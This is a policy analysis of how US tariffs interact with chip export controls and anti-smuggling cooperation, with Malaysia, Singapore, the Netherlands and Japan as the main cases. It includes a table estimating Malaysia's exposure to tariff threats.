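The November 2026 chip rule brings import measures into export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and a lower status in the US export control system. It will also consider Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the people involved.

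Unlike a broad tariff, an import restriction of this kind would depend on what a government does about smuggling, and it could apply only to particular countries or products. Washington could also lift it once the government acted, which would give that government a reason to act. Malaysian goods, by contrast, have faced the 10% forced-labour tariff since July regardless of how many chips are smuggled.

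There is a precedent from the 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian one, had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. With American sanctions looming, Japan toughened its export control law and added inspectors. In 1988 Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. That was one flagrant case involving a close ally, so we may not learn much from it about dozens of small resellers in Southeast Asia.

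The present threat is also vague, because BIS has not said how much smuggling a government must overlook before it counts as tolerating evasion. BIS can't impose tariffs, so the president or USTR would have to act under a trade law, which can require months of investigation.

A broad tariff can weaken this threat by imposing part of the threatened tariff in advance. The table applies a 25% tariff, assumed to be the highest rate Washington would plausibly impose on Malaysia, to 2024 exports. It excludes semiconductors, worth RM56.2 billion, from the general tariff because they are exempt. Excluding other exempt electronics as well would make the first two figures smaller.

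| Threat to Malaysia | Rise in tariff | Extra duty a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on most goods, if Malaysia now paid nothing | 25 points | RM36 billion |
| 25% on most goods, if Malaysia already paid the proposed 18% | 7 points | RM10 billion |
| 25% on semiconductors, now exempt | 25 points | RM14 billion |

With the 18% tariff in place, the general tariff threat shrinks by more than two-thirds. Malaysia's exempt chip exports would then be the larger target, although many belong to American companies such as Intel, which packages chips in Penang. Phase 2 of the chip tariff could also remove the threat to tax those exports by actually taxing them.

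Supporters of tariffs reasonably reply that Washington can reward a country by cutting a tariff as well as punish one by raising it. Cutting Malaysia's rate from 18% to zero would be worth RM26 billion a year. Added to the earlier figure, that equals the original RM36 billion, so on paper Washington has lost no leverage. But the reward works only if Malaysia believes the cut would last and Washington offers it in return for work against chip smuggling. After Article 7.4 and the events of 2026, Malaysia has little reason to believe the cut would last, and Washington has so far offered tariff cuts for trade deals as a whole.

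### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The most important case of partners adopting American chip controls didn't involve new tariffs. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China on 7 October 2022, and by the end of January 2023 it had reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's older lithography machines that September.

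The United States had been easing tariffs on Europe and Japan. In 2022 it replaced its 25% duty on their steel with quotas that let in a set amount duty-free.

The United States put considerable pressure on the Netherlands through export controls. The October 2022 rules barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. ASML's machines also contain American parts, including light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could have used its foreign direct product rule to claim authority over the machines if the Dutch government had refused to act. When Washington widened that rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but not Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia or Singapore.

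That exemption was close to an ideal form of pressure because it applied to the same goods as the request, and a government could earn it by passing a law.

Chinese fabs stocked up during the eleven months between the American rule and the Dutch one. China accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023, up from 24% the quarter before. The Netherlands and Japan are imperfect comparisons for Malaysia, because they are treaty allies that share many of Washington's worries about China, while Malaysia is not an ally and is reluctant to choose sides.

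The Dutch and Japanese cases also count against the strongest version of the argument that tariffs drive partners away. The United States imposed tariffs on both countries in 2025, and neither withdrew its export controls. Once a country has written a control into its own law and its companies have adjusted, a trade dispute may not be enough to reverse it. Tariffs are more likely to hinder new requests, such as stopping ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to China, because a government whose exporters are angry finds it harder to agree.

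### Two lists in nine days

All five countries on the licence list also face proposed tariff increases. Nine days after BIS issued the chip rule, USTR proposed its excess-capacity tariffs on 14 economies, including the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. The same day, it proposed extra tariffs on Brazil, the fifth country, in a separate case, as IndustryWeek reported.

The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose cooperation the chip controls need most, also face proposed tariffs. Vietnam faces the highest proposed rate but is not on the licence list, while the United Arab Emirates needs licences for advanced chips but is not among the 14 economies on the tariff list. The two lists come from different agencies, and some overlap was almost inevitable because USTR investigated most of America's large trading partners. A country's place on the tariff list does not show how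 well it polices chips.

The proposed tariff is hardest to explain in Singapore's case. Its ceiling is 20%, the same as China's, even though Singapore is prosecuting a $390 million server case and has charged no duty on American goods under a free trade agreement in force since 2004. According to The Straits Times, USTR's findings against Singapore include industrial plans, policies that promote saving and inadequate labour protections. A crackdown on smugglers would address none of these. Signing a reciprocal trade agreement would halve the rate, and an American official expects the proposals to bring more such deals, possibly at the G20 summit in December. If those deals contain clauses like Malaysia's, the tariffs will have led to more written promises on export controls.

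The two measures drew different responses. After the chip rule, Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls (AsiaOne). Within two days, Malaysia was asking Washington to clarify the rules on licences and on data centre services for third parties, and was investigating alleged re-exports (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). A Malaysian deputy minister then told parliament that customs and enforcement agencies would help review AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

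The governments of Malaysia and Singapore both rejected the accusation after the tariff proposal. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country "does not have excess capacity in its manufacturing sectors" that distorts global markets (Xinhua's *Malaysia rejects U.S. excess-capacity claims* (2026)). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called the American claims "misguided and wrong".

This is limited evidence, because announcing a review takes little effort and the chip rule carried its own threat of import restrictions. Still, the chip rule gave the two governments a specific task and a reason to do it, since their companies want the chips, while the tariff proposal mostly called on them to accept that their economic policies were unfair.

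### Hedging

Malaysia shows how tariffs can encourage a partner to hedge, cooperating just enough to avoid punishment while keeping its options open with China. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, called Article 5.1 of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States its "most damaging clause" because it would force Malaysia to take Washington's side, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. Yin (2025), in *Malaysia’s Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, a critique from a Malaysian research institute, objected that the security and export control obligations went far beyond trade and reduced the country's freedom to set its own policy.

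Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule imposed some of the same controls under domestic law and is still in force. Putting export controls into a tariff deal made them part of an argument about sovereignty and let opponents attack the controls and the deal together.

On 1 December 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not accept similar limits on Chinese or other foreign investors (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He had put this position to Trump in Manila, and to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Malaysia is evidently treating chips and trade as one negotiation, whatever Washington intends.

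The condition Anwar described is odd because the November rule mainly concerns advanced chips entering Malaysia, not chips made there. He may have been describing a separate American demand or summarising the rule loosely. Either way, the investors he refuses to restrict include the Chinese companies that Washington worries about most.

Five days later Anwar told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the American restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs. He had also raised the matter with Wong, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). If Malaysia and Singapore start negotiating together, Washington will find it harder to offer one of them better terms in exchange for stricter checks.
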